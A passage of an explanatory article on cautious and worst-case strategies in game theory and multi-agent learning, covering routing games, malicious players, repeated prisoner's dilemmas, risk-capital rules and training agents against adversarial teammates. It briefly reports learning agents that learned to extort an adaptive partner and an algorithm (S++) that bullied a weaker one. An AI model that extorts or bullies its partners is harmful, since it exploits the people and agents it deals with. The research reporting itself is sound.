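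That loss depends on the drivers being unsure how many of them there are. If they knew there were only 180, they could work out that the second road never takes more than 10.8 minutes, and under strict worst-case play they would choose it. Meir and Parkes's drivers apply their uncertainty to each road separately, so the worst-case traffic they consider can add up to more cars than exist.

For r up to about 2.7, cautious drivers never exceed the 4/3 that selfish drivers can reach. For r above 4, they exceed it in some networks. Between those values, the known bounds don't determine whether they can exceed it.

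Drivers who minimise their largest possible regret can tolerate more uncertainty than drivers who minimise their worst-case time, though Meir and Parkes worked this out only for two-road networks of Pigou's type. In these networks, the regret-based rule reaches the optimum when r is about 3.7. At r = 10 its worst ratio is about 1.57, compared with 2.78 for the rule based on worst-case time. Guarding against regret also loses less than guarding against the worst case in the traveller's dilemma.

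Real drivers would differ in how cautious they are. Meir and Parkes first published a bound for such mixed populations that covered every linear network, then restricted it to parallel roads between the same two places after Philip Brown told them of a counterexample. On parallel roads, a small share of extremely cautious drivers does limited damage, roughly in proportion to its size, unlike one cautious player in the minimum-effort game.

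Pigou's roads and the stag hunt also differ in who bears the loss. Suppose 1,000 drivers have agreed to split evenly between Pigou's roads, and one driver on the second road, with r = 10, gets nervous and moves to the first. That driver now spends 60 minutes instead of 30, while the 499 who stay each save 0.06 minutes, or almost 30 minutes in total. Worst-case play here means using less of a shared resource, so the cautious driver bears the whole loss and its partners gain nearly as much. In the stag hunt, worst-case play means withdrawing from a joint task, and the cooperating partner loses three times as much as the cautious agent.

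### Not knowing how many others there are

Players can also be cautious about a fact while trusting everyone's behaviour. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Two-terminal routing games with unknown active players*, studied this with a safety-level equilibrium. Each player minimises its worst-case cost over everything it doesn't know about the situation, assuming that the others keep to their equilibrium strategies. In these games, players don't know how many of the n potential players are active. More traffic never makes a road faster, so the worst case is that all n are active, and each player behaves as if they were.

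In their example, each player sends one unit of goods and chooses how to split it between two roads. The upper road's delay equals its traffic, and the lower road's delay is its traffic plus 1. Two players are active.

- If both know this, each sends 2/3 of its goods by the upper road and pays 13/9, or about 1.444.
- If each knows only that there are at most three players, it sends 5/8 by the upper road and pays 23/16, or 1.4375.

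Both players gain only about half a percent from not knowing. A split of 5/8 is also the best that two players making the same choice can do.

Ashlagi and colleagues found that for linear delays and k active players, the benefit of ignorance peaks when there are 2k − 1 potential players. Each active player then plans for 2k − 2 others, twice the k − 1 it actually faces. The same doubling made r = 2 ideal in Meir and Parkes's model, for the same reason.

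Too much uncertainty again removes the benefit, at least on parallel roads when players can split their goods. If k is large enough, the benefit disappears at k(k + 1) − 1 potential players and does not return at higher numbers. For k = 10, the formulas give a peak at 19 potential players and no benefit from 109 onwards. If each player must instead send its whole load along one road, ignorance never hurts, again for large enough k. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Resource Selection Games with Unknown Number of Players*, concludes that an organiser who knows the true number of players and wants their costs to be low should keep that number secret.

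That advice depends on how players deal with uncertainty. *The Value of Ignorance about the Number of Players* (Alon, Meir and Tennenholtz, 2013) studies players who know the probabilities and minimise their expected cost. Telling these players how many others are playing typically helps, sometimes enormously. Hiding the number can still help, by a factor of at most the number of players.

Their example of a large gain is a bar for 100 people. It is pleasant with up to 98 guests and cramped with 99, which costs each guest 1. With all 100, the police close it and everyone suffers badly. Staying home costs 2. Almost always, exactly 99 people are free to go. If they know this, all 99 go and the total cost is 99. If they don't, the small chance of a police raid keeps one person at home, and the total averages about 3. These people are not worst-case players, but their fear of a rare disaster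 has the same effect, because it keeps attendance just below the level at which the bar becomes cramped.

### When some players really are hostile

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) adds actual adversaries to the game, players whose only aim is to raise everyone else's costs. The price of malice is the selfish players' total cost in the worst equilibrium with a given number of hostile players, divided by their total cost in the worst equilibrium without any. Multiplying it by the price of anarchy gives the ratio of the selfish players' total cost in the worst equilibrium with hostile players to the optimal total cost without them.

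The game is about computer viruses. Each computer on a grid has an owner, who can install protection at a cost of 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach, and each infection costs the computer's owner more than 1. Suppose there are 100 computers and an infection costs 10. A computer in a connected group of k unprotected ones has a k in 100 chance of infection, so its owner's expected loss is k/10. Protection is worth installing if the group would otherwise have more than 10 computers.

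Hostile players claim to be protected when they aren't. For example, two unprotected groups of 10 might be separated by one computer that is supposed to be protected. Each member expects to lose 1, the same as protection would cost. If the computer between them belongs to a hostile player, the groups form one connected group of 21, and the expected loss for each of the 20 other players is 2.1 instead of 1.

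The damage depends on what the selfish players know. In *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems*, Schmid (2007) reports that if they don't know that hostile players exist, the price of malice is always at least 1 and grows more than proportionally with the number of hostile players. If they know the number and minimise their worst possible cost, more of them install protection. The price of malice can then fall below 1, leaving the selfish players better off than if everyone had been selfish. Schmid calls this gain the "fear factor" and reports that in this game it stays below a fixed limit however many computers there are.

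Fear helps here because selfish players otherwise install too little protection. Each considers only its own risk and ignores the neighbours it would shield. Schmid suggests using the threat of malicious players to increase cooperation in networks. In this model the threat alone produces the benefit, because once players distrust every claim to be protected, the actual liars have little further effect. But the suggestion only makes sense for a group that is failing to cooperate. If the players had already installed as much protection as the group needed, more fear could only make them install too much.

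Caution also has an unusually low cost for a single computer at the edge of one of those groups of 10. Installing protection and staying unprotected both cost 1 if everyone is honest, but installing protection lowers the cost by 1.1 if the neighbour is lying. It also makes the group smaller for the other nine.

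## Can an agent keep its guarantee and still reach cooperation over repeated play?

An agent that will meet the same partner many times can cooperate once and stop if the partner doesn't respond. It risks one bad round for a reward that can last through all the remaining rounds.

### One hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. Always defecting, the worst-case choice, guarantees at least 1 point a round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Here are the agent's totals over 100 rounds.

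| Agent's strategy | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 100 | 103 |
| Tit-for-tat | 99 | 300 |

Tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round against a constant defector and 1 in each of the other 99. A constant defector earns 4 in the first round against tit-for-tat and 1 in each of the others. Compared with always defecting, tit-for-tat therefore loses 1 against a constant defector and gains 197 against another tit-for-tat player, so it does better on average if the chance of meeting one is above 1 in 198. The choice matters as much to a tit-for-tat partner, which earns 99 against a constant defector and 300 against another tit-for-tat player.

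Tit-for-tat earns at least 99 against any opponent. After a round in which it earns 0, it defects until its partner cooperates, and it earns 4 in that round. Game theorists call a strategy epsilon-safe if its worst-case payoff is at most epsilon below the security level. Tit-for-tat is epsilon-safe here with epsilon equal to 1, however many rounds the game lasts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how tit-for-tat won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. All 63 entrants in the second tournament had seen the results of the first. But no strategy is best against every set of opponents. Constant defection earns more than tit-for-tat against partners who ignore earlier rounds.

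### The folk theorem

Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability p. Two agents agree to cooperate, and each will defect forever if the other breaks the agreement. An agent that defects gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so keeping the agreement is at least as good as defecting when 2p/(1 − p) ≥ 1, that is, when p ≥ 1/3.

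The folk theorem extends this argument to other agreements. If the players are patient enough, any pattern of play that gives each of them an average payoff above its security level can be an equilibrium of a repeated two-player game. Each player sticks to the pattern because the other can punish a breach by holding its payoff down to that level.

The theorem doesn't determine which agreement the players will reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, they could cooperate in every round and average 3 each, or take turns exploiting each other and average 2 each. The agent could also cooperate in every round while its partner cooperates in slightly more than a third of them, so the agent averages just over 1 and the partner almost 3.67. Constant defection by both players is still an equilibrium. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but it also turns a game with one equilibrium into one with very many,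 and the players may fail to settle on a good one.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies learning agents that sometimes act at random in a repeated game of this kind. Constant defection was stable in every case, while unconditional cooperation was never stable. Strategies that respond to the partner were stable only under certain conditions, such as when the agents gave enough weight to future rounds.

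A known last round causes a different problem. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither risks later retaliation by defecting in it. Their choices in round 99 then can't affect round 100, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people nonetheless play long games of fixed length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds. A player who sees a slight chance that its partner won't follow this reasoning may do better by cooperating for a while. The stag hunt doesn't have this problem, because joining is a best reply to a partner that joins, even in the last round.

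### Risk capital

Tit-for-tat risks its full 1 in the first round. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule that lets an agent start with a much smaller risk and increase it as the partner responds. Risk capital here means epsilon, the amount by which the agent may fall short of its security level. The rule adapts an earlier one for zero-sum games by Ganzfried and Sandholm, in which a player risks only what it has already won in expectation.

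Their prisoner's dilemma payoffs are the ones above divided by 4, so mutual cooperation gives each player 0.75 and the security level, v, is 0.25. In each round, the agent does the following.

1. It considers two possible partners. One always makes the reply that hurts the agent most. The other will cooperate more in future if the agent cooperates often enough now, and less if it doesn't.
2. It gives the helpful partner a weight of epsilon and the harmful one a weight of 1 − epsilon, and makes its best reply to that mixture.
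3. It updates its risk capital by the rule: new epsilon = old epsilon + expected payoff − v, with a ceiling of 1.

The agent's balance rises by 0.75 when it defects and its partner cooperates, and by 0.5 when both cooperate. It doesn't change when both defect, and it falls by 0.25 when the agent cooperates and its partner defects. The ceiling on the balance limits how much the agent can lose if its partner starts defecting after a long run of cooperation, because a full balance covers only four rounds of unreturned cooperation.

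To see why the balance grows so fast, suppose the agent is willing to lose 0.01 over the whole game and uses its whole balance whenever it has one. In each round, its partner cooperates with the same probability that the agent did in the round before.

| Round | Agent cooperates | Partner cooperates | Agent's balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0% | 4% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 12% | 0% | 0 |
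| 4 | 0% | 12% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 36% | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 0% | 36% | 0.27 |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 0.02 |

Every 0.25 the agent risks brings back 0.75 when the partner responds, so its rate of cooperation triples every two rounds. From round 10 onwards, both can cooperate every time. Starting with a tenth of the budget delays this by only about four rounds, but an agent with a budget of zero never starts to cooperate.

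Roman and colleagues prove a general version. The agent's permitted rate of cooperation in one round is at most its rate in the previous round plus C times its rate two rounds back. C is what the agent gains from the partner's response, divided by what it loses when its cooperation is not returned. When C is 1, the bound follows the Fibonacci sequence, and the rate grows by a factor of up to 1.62 a round. In this prisoner's dilemma, C is 3 and the factor is up to 2.30. The rate in the example grows more slowly, by a factor of about 1.73 a round, because the agent's own cooperation also reduces its payoff along the way.

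Write g for the growth factor. The agent then needs about I = log(1/epsilon)/log(g) rounds before it can cooperate with certainty. Compared with full cooperation over T rounds, which would pay V in total, its loss is at least

(I/T) × V − d × epsilon × (g^(I+1) − 1)/(g − 1)

where d is the most that a partner's full cooperation can add to the agent's payoff in the next round. The first term is the value of I rounds of full cooperation, and the second is what the agent earns while it builds up. Once the game is longer than I rounds, neither term depends on its length. With epsilon at 0.01, I is 6 in this prisoner's dilemma, so the bound is the same for a thousand rounds as for a hundred. Under slightly stronger assumptions, Roman and colleagues show that some epsilon-safe strategy achieves the bound exactly.

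### What the guarded agents earned

Roman and colleagues trained neural networks to play 100 rounds using this rule and compared them with ordinary agents trained only to maximise their own reward. In their stag hunt, a player who joins gets 1 if the other player also joins and 0 if not, while a player who works alone gets 0.75 if the other joins and 0.25 if not. The security level over 100 rounds is 25 in both games.

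| Average total for the agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 75 | 100 |
| Two ordinary agents | 25.01 | 99.53 |
| Two guarded agents, no starting capital | 34.12 | 27.02 |
| Two guarded agents, starting capital of 1 | 45.35 | 73.36 |
| Ordinary agent against an adversary | 25.00 | 0.13 |
| Guarded agent against an adversary, no starting capital | 24.82 | 24.85 |
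| Guarded agent against an adversary, starting capital of 1 | 24.64 | 24.60 |

Starting capital gains guarded agents much more with each other than it loses them against an adversary. In the stag hunt, it raises each agent's payoff by 46 when two guarded agents play together and lowers a guarded agent's payoff by 0.25 against an adversary, so it is worthwhile if even 1 partner in 186 is another guarded agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain is 11, the loss is 0.18, and the threshold is 1 partner in 63.

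Without starting capital, two guarded agents have trouble starting to cooperate. Both defect and earn exactly their security level, so neither balance changes unless one of them cooperates by accident. In Roman and colleagues' simulations of the rule, 5% of actions were random, which was enough to start some cooperation.

It is less clear that an agent should be guarded in the stag hunt, where ordinary agents already cooperate almost perfectly with each other. Against an ordinary partner, a guarded agent with starting capital earns 95.19 and an ordinary agent earns 99.53, so the guarded agent does better overall only if more than about 15% of partners are adversaries. If the other partners are all of the agent's own kind, each agent earns 73.36 in a guarded pair and 99.53 in an ordinary pair, and being guarded is better only if adversaries make up more than half of the population.

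In the prisoner's dilemma, the unguarded agents were trained to expect that cooperation would lead to more cooperation. They earned 55.21 with each other but only 9.89 against an adversary. When a guarded agent without starting capital played one of them, it earned 57.84 and its partner earned 46.72, so the cooperative partner again bore some of the loss from the agent's caution. These results come from three training runs per agent in two very simple games, but the gap between the loss from starting capital and its benefit is so wide that the exact numbers hardly matter.

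### Finding out what kind of partner it is

Earlier work treated the same problem as one of identifying the partner. *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) proposed three criteria for a learning algorithm in repeated games.

- Against a chosen class of opponents, it earns nearly as much as the best reply to the actual opponent would.
- Against a copy of itself, it earns nearly as much as it would in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
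- Against anyone else, it earns at least nearly its security level.

The algorithm has to meet all three requirements with high probability after a learning period of reasonable length. The proposed algorithm first tests its partner, then picks a strategy to suit that partner. If its average payoff falls below the security level, it temporarily switches to the maximin strategy. In a tournament of 200,000-round games, it outperformed the existing algorithms in nearly every type of game.

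The criteria can be weak, depending on the chosen class of opponents. Powers and Shoham's algorithm targeted opponents whose play doesn't depend on earlier rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to any such opponent is to defect, so an algorithm could meet all three criteria and still earn 1 a round against tit-for-tat instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Algorithms that minimise regret have the same weakness, because they calculate regret as if the partner's moves were fixed.

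Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, widened the class of opponents to include those that react to the last few rounds. Their algorithm, Manipulator, can offer a deal that gives both sides more than their security levels. If the partner breaks the deal, Manipulator can hold the partner to its security level until it returns to the deal.

Testing such partners can greatly reduce an agent's payoff. One partner may always cooperate, while another may play grim trigger, cooperating until the agent defects once and then defecting forever. The agent can tell them apart only by defecting, after which the grim partner will never cooperate again. Over 100 rounds, an agent that defects from the start earns 400 instead of 300 from the unconditional cooperator, and 103 instead of 300 from the grim partner. It gains 100 or loses 197, so the test raises its expected payoff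 only if the unconditional cooperator is at least about twice as likely as the grim one. By comparison, an agent that cooperates to test for tit-for-tat loses only 1 if its partner always defects. An agent unsure of its partner therefore has a strong reason to begin by cooperating and to avoid defecting as a test.

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) is the largest comparison of these methods. It tested 25 algorithms against each other in 144 types of game with two players and two actions each, over 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and ranked them on six measures. An algorithm called S++ came first or second on every measure at every length, with an average rank of 1.2. A version of Manipulator was next, at 3.7. A more general form of tit-for-tat averaged 15.3, because it did well in prisoner's dilemmas but poorly in many other games.

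S++ chooses among a set of expert strategies, including the maximin strategy. It keeps an aspiration level, which is its estimate of the payoff per round it can get, and considers only experts that could reach that level. The level moves towards its recent payoffs, so if cooperation keeps failing, the level falls and experts with lower potential payoffs become eligible again. S++ also ranked first at every length on its worst result against the other algorithms, so it achieved its high average without giving up protection against this set of opponents. This doesn't guarantee protection against every possible opponent.

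S++ cooperated less often with people than with other algorithms, reaching the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, although pairs of people also often failed to cooperate. Crandall and colleagues then let the players exchange messages before each round and had S++ use them to announce its plans. The messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and S++ and between pairs of people.

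*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* studies a case between full cooperation and worst-case play. In its game, two players divide a set of blocks. They can share the blocks fairly in an efficient but risky way, or in a less efficient but safer way called aloof cooperation. A cautious agent in a game like this can reduce its risk by giving up only part of the surplus.

### Mistakes

So far, every player has done what it intended. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection, and they then take turns defecting, so each averages 2 a round instead of 3. Another mistake can restore cooperation or lead to constant mutual defection. In the long run, all four combinations of actions are equally common, so each player averages 2 no matter how rare the mistakes are. Two grim-trigger players do even worse, because a single mistake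 ends their cooperation for good.

Forgiveness fixes most of this but weakens the guarantee. Two players who use tit-for-tat but overlook one defection in ten, and who each make a mistake in 1% of rounds, average 2.83 a round. But against a constant defector, such a player cooperates in a tenth of rounds and loses about 11 over 100 rounds, compared with 1 for strict tit-for-tat.

Another strategy, win-stay-lose-shift, cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects if they did different things. If both players use it, they each defect once after a mistake and then go back to cooperating. But against a constant defector it cooperates every other round and earns 50 over 100 rounds, half its security level. It therefore handles mistakes better than tit-for-tat but protects the agent less well.

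The risk capital rule offers a way to keep the guarantee and still reach cooperation. The agent's balance grows as its partner cooperates, so the agent can overlook an occasional defection by a long-time cooperator but not by a partner that has never cooperated. By forgiving defections, the agent can lose at most its starting capital plus what it has already won.

### Partners who leave and come back under a new name

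Tit-for-tat can lose 1 to each partner. An agent that plays 100 rounds with one defector loses 1, but an agent that meets 100 defectors for one round each loses 100. When meetings are never repeated, the agent can't recover that loss. An agent could keep one balance for all its partners, but then newcomers who defect once and leave would use up the balance built with loyal partners.

The ability to leave also undermines the folk theorem, because a player can't punish someone who has left. A player who defects against a tit-for-tat partner, leaves and starts again with a new one earns 4 every round, more than the 3 they would get by staying.

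Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study games in which anonymous players can defect, leave and start again with a new partner. Cooperation can last if every new pair starts with a period of low payoffs, which they call hazing. In one of their games, each player gets 1 from mutual defection, 2 from partial cooperation and 8 from full cooperation. A defector gets 11 against a partial cooperator and 17 against a full one. Each new pair defects in the first round, partly cooperates in the second, and fully cooperates from then on. A player who keeps defecting in the second round and leaving averages 6 a round, and one who waits until the third averages about 6.67. A player who stays and cooperates averages nearly 8 in the long run, so nobody gains by leaving.

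In the prisoner's dilemma, one opening round of mutual defection is enough to sustain cooperation between patient players. Someone who defects in the second round and leaves for a new partner averages (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 per round, less than the 3 available from staying. Worst-case play in the first round therefore becomes part of the cooperative strategy. Each player loses 2 per partner through this hazing, and it works only if everyone does it, because otherwise defectors look for partners who skip it. The two players' payoffs can also be unequal. Fleischmann and colleagues give a symmetric game in which the hazing that sacrifices the least payoff gives one player 5 and the other 50.

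The same problem came up earlier with online identities. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that much cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment at first, but that this unavoidably leaves society worse off. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* shows that tit-for-tat isn't stable against players who keep shedding their identities unless a new identity costs enough. In the prisoner's dilemma above, any cost over 1 would make shedding an identity unprofitable, since leaving gains only 1 a round. A registration fee or a lasting record could therefore replace the poor treatment of newcomers.

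People can still cooperate when their partners change every round, if they can talk to them. In the experiment described in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people met a new partner in each of ten rounds, knew whether it was a person or an AI agent, and exchanged messages with it before choosing whether to cooperate. They cooperated with agents that acted fairly about as often as with other people, and less often with selfish agents and agents that always cooperated.

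### A partner that keeps almost everything

The guarantee does not ensure a fair share. Suppose a partner cooperates 60% of the time after the agent has cooperated, and never after it has defected. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now, but it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round from 0 to 60%, which adds 1.8 to the agent's expected payoff. The agent's best reply is therefore to cooperate every time, which gives it an average of 1.8 a round and the partner 3.4.

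If the partner lowers its rate to 35%, cooperating is still the best reply, but the agent now averages 1.05 and the partner 3.65. Over 100 rounds the agent earns 105, which is above its guarantee of 100 but far below the 300 it would earn from mutual cooperation. Under the risk capital rule, the agent's balance would grow slightly, so the agent would get no warning. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect an agent from accepting less than its fair share.

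In experiments, Powers and Shoham's first algorithm always gave in to an opponent that committed to its own preferred outcome. S++ also learned to accept bullying from a stubborn opponent in the game of chicken, and it bullied a weaker learning algorithm.

An agent could refuse such terms and defect until the partner offers better ones. In the 35% case, refusing lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05 a round and the partner's by 2.65. In the 60% case, it lowers them by 0.8 and 2.4, so the agent loses less by refusing the worse offer. Refusing only helps if the partner adapts, and the agent needs some idea of a fair share, which a security level can't provide. The agent could also reject a partner that just has a different convention in mind.

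### Games too large to solve

All of these rules compare the agent's payoff with its security level, but in most real dealings nobody knows that level exactly, and errors in estimating it add up over the rounds. Suppose an agent in Roman and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma believes the level is 0.20 a round when it is really 0.25. Against a constant defector, it earns 0.25 by defecting and counts 0.05 of that as winnings, which it can then risk by cooperating. Over 100 rounds it can lose 5 of its guaranteed 25. If it overestimates the level, its balance can run out before the partner has had time to respond.

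Recent work has made most progress in zero-sum games, where the aim is to profit from a weak opponent's mistakes without becoming vulnerable. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a player can do this in repeated games with essentially no expected risk by combining minimax play with a method that minimises regret. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes agents that calculate exactly how much each new strategy could lose, but only in games small enough for a computer to solve fully.

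The method in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) might carry over to larger games. Its agent starts from a strategy with a known guarantee and may use only strategies whose worst case is at most a fixed amount below that guarantee, so it doesn't need to know the true security level. An agent in a mixed-motive game could do the same with a simple fallback, such as the ordinary post in the delivery agents example, which yields 0.4 whatever the partner does. However, the limit applies to each strategy separately, so the total possible loss grows with the number of rounds, unlike under the risk capital rule.

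Another approach is to estimate vulnerability by testing. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) rewards an agent in training for its payoff with cooperative partners and penalises it for how much a set of adversaries can gain from it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the adversaries' gain is what they earn above the payoff from mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat isn't exploitable by this measure, because a constant defector earns 103 from it over 100 rounds, compared with 300 from mutual cooperation. The training therefore gives the agent no incentive to defect constantly.

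The measure is much weaker than a worst-case guarantee in two respects. It is an average, so it can hide one adversary's large gains behind the poor results of others. It also counts only what the adversaries gain, so it leaves out opponents that hurt the agent without profiting, even though worst-case play is meant to guard against them.

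## What happens when agents trained for the worst partner meet a cooperative one?

Many games are too large for anyone to calculate a worst-case strategy exactly, so designers often use reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays a game many times and shifts towards whatever earned more reward. How cautious the agent becomes depends on which partners it practises with and how its designers combine its results with them into one objective.

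### Three training objectives

Suppose the designers have a pool of practice partners. The agent's policy, π, is its complete plan for choosing actions. Write U(π, σ) for what the policy earns on average with partner σ, and U*(σ) for the most that any policy could earn with that partner. The designers can look for the policy with

- the best average score, which is the largest average of U(π, σ) over the pool,
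- the best worst-case score, which is the largest value of min_σ U(π, σ), or
- the smallest worst-case regret, which is the smallest value of max_σ [U*(σ) − U(π, σ)].

The worst-case score is a narrower version of the security level because it is the minimum over only the partners in the pool, not over everything a partner could do.

Suppose the pool contains a helper and a saboteur, and the agent can learn either a bold policy or a timid one.

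| Policy | With the helper | With the saboteur | Average | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Timid | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The timid policy scores 7 less than the bold policy with the helper and 1 more with the saboteur. It is therefore better by worst-case score, while the bold policy is better by average score and worst-case regret. The timid policy scores more overall only if more than seven in eight partners are saboteurs, but it ranks first by worst-case score even if the designers expect one saboteur in a million.

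The average score also has a weakness, because it depends on how many partners of each kind the designers put in the pool. With one helper and eight saboteurs, the timid policy has the higher average. The results under the two worst-case objectives would not depend on how many copies of the saboteur the pool contained.

If the agent learned to tell the two partners apart, it could earn 10 with the helper and 1 with the saboteur, and its regret would be zero with both. But its worst score would be 1, the same as the timid policy's, so training on the worst-case score would not reward the agent for learning to work with the helper.

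If one possible partner is a saboteur that holds every policy to 0, every policy has the same worst score, so training for the worst case gives no basis for choosing between them. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) point out in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* that minimizing regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score with the same partner, avoids this problem because no policy has any regret with the saboteur. But designers must then know the best possible score with each partner, which can mean training a separate agent for every one.

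### Three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Villin and colleagues compared the objectives in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators got 4 each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got 0. The training pool had nine partners, including a constant cooperator, a constant defector and tit-for-tat. As the agent learned, the training procedure paired it more often with the partners with whom it had the lowest score or the highest regret. The researchers then tested it with 512 new partners, each a partly random variation on one of the nine.

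| Training objective | Average score | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Worst-case score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| None (practice with copies of itself) | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

The agent trained on its worst-case score secured 3, the security level for three rounds. Its worst regret was 9, the same as a constant defector's loss when it meets its own copy and each earns 3 instead of 12.

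It also had the highest average with the new partners, although with the original nine it averaged 7.69, compared with 8.54 for the agent trained for the average score. These averages count only the agent's own payoff, so they make it look better than it is. Defecting against a constant cooperator for three rounds earns the agent 15 and the partner nothing.

Villin and colleagues attribute the agent's high regret to its training, which shifted almost all of its practice to a partner that always defects, so it never learned how to respond to cooperation. They suggest that another policy could match its worst-case score and do better with cooperative partners.

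They also prove that a guarantee learned from a pool of partners carries over to similar partners, with a loss that grows with the difference between partners and with the square of the number of rounds. In this experiment, the formula allows a loss of up to 11.25 from a guarantee of 3, so it ensures nothing, though the guarantee held in practice.

Training with a varied pool of partners can lead to cooperation without any worst-case objective. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents that learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma after training with both fixed strategies and other learning agents. Agents trained with fixed strategies learned to adapt to their partner during a game. An agent trained against one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it. When two extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other towards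 cooperation.

### Saboteurs are poor teachers

An agent trained against the worst partner learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but it may learn nothing in games where both players share one reward. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) studied a foraging game, in which two agents collect apples, and five kitchens from the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare dishes together.

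One training method, Minimax Return, repeatedly generated teammates that made the agent's score as low as possible. The researchers' own method, ROTATE, generated teammates with whom the agent had high regret but who could still do well with some other partner. The researchers tested the agents with 9 to 13 unfamiliar, competent teammates per game. The worst-teammate columns give the agent's score as a share of the best known score with that teammate.

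| Game | Average, Minimax Return | Average, ROTATE | Worst teammate, Minimax Return | Worst teammate, ROTATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (% of food) | 19.0 | 89.5 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Forced Coordination | 36.3 | 107.0 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Coordination Ring | 77.9 | 115.5 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Cramped Room | 107.9 | 175.1 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Counter Circuit | 64.6 | 83.2 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 258.6 | 251.7 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

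In five of the six games, agents trained against the worst teammates did worse both on average and with their least compatible teammate. Training with saboteurs did not prepare them for a teammate who shared their goal but went about it differently. The loss was largest in foraging and Forced Coordination, where agents earn almost nothing unless they coordinate. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can work alone, so caution did not lower their scores, just as a safe outside option limits the loss in coordination games.

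The results were similar when Wang and colleagues used teammates that imitated recorded human play. Minimax Return reached 25% of the reference score in Forced Coordination, compared with 61% for ROTATE, and the two were about level in Asymmetric Advantages, at 73% and 70%. The tests included no saboteurs, so they show how much this training hurts play with cooperative partners but not how much it protects against sabotage.

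Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to how agents learn. If a teammate blocks the kitchen, the score is low whatever the agent does, so the agent can't find out which of its actions would have helped a better teammate. Lauffer, Shah and Carroll (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call the same problem self-sabotage, because a partner that shares the agent's reward can lower the agent's score only by lowering its own.

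Switching to regret does not fix this if the training procedure generates teammates instead of drawing them from a fixed pool. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent earns 5 with one teammate whatever it does, and either 1 or 0 with another. It has no regret with the first, so a procedure that generates teammates for high regret produces the second. In another small game, where either player could end the task with a sabotage move, teammates generated for regret alone were almost certain to sabotage in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while teammates generated by ROTATE almost never did.

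The remedies all limit how bad a practice partner can be. ROTATE rewards practice partners for being able to do well with some teammate. Lauffer and colleagues require each partner's policy to be the best one to play with some possible teammate. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) allows only partners that a model trained on cooperative play can produce. But very cooperative partners aren't always the best for training. In Counter Circuit, ROTATE's agents did best with new teammates when the reward for competence was moderate.

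### When training for bad partners costs nothing

Villin and colleagues' cooking experiment had the opposite result from Wang and colleagues' kitchen experiment. Villin's group trained ten practice partners with different attitudes to risk and to other players' rewards, and ten more for testing. With the test partners, agents trained on their worst-case score averaged 195.7, those trained on regret 172.2 and those trained on the average score 151.4. The worst-case agents also had the highest minimum score, 66.0, compared with 33.6 for the average-score agents.

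The worst-case agents even averaged more with their original practice partners than the other agents did, 266.9 against 209.7. The other agents were trained to maximize exactly that average, so the gap must come from their learning less well, not from the worst-case objective itself. Villin and colleagues suggest that extra practice with difficult partners works like a curriculum. The difficult partners were other cooks who also earned a reward for soup. The procedure also chose a random partner 5% of the time, so the agent still got some practice with easier ones.

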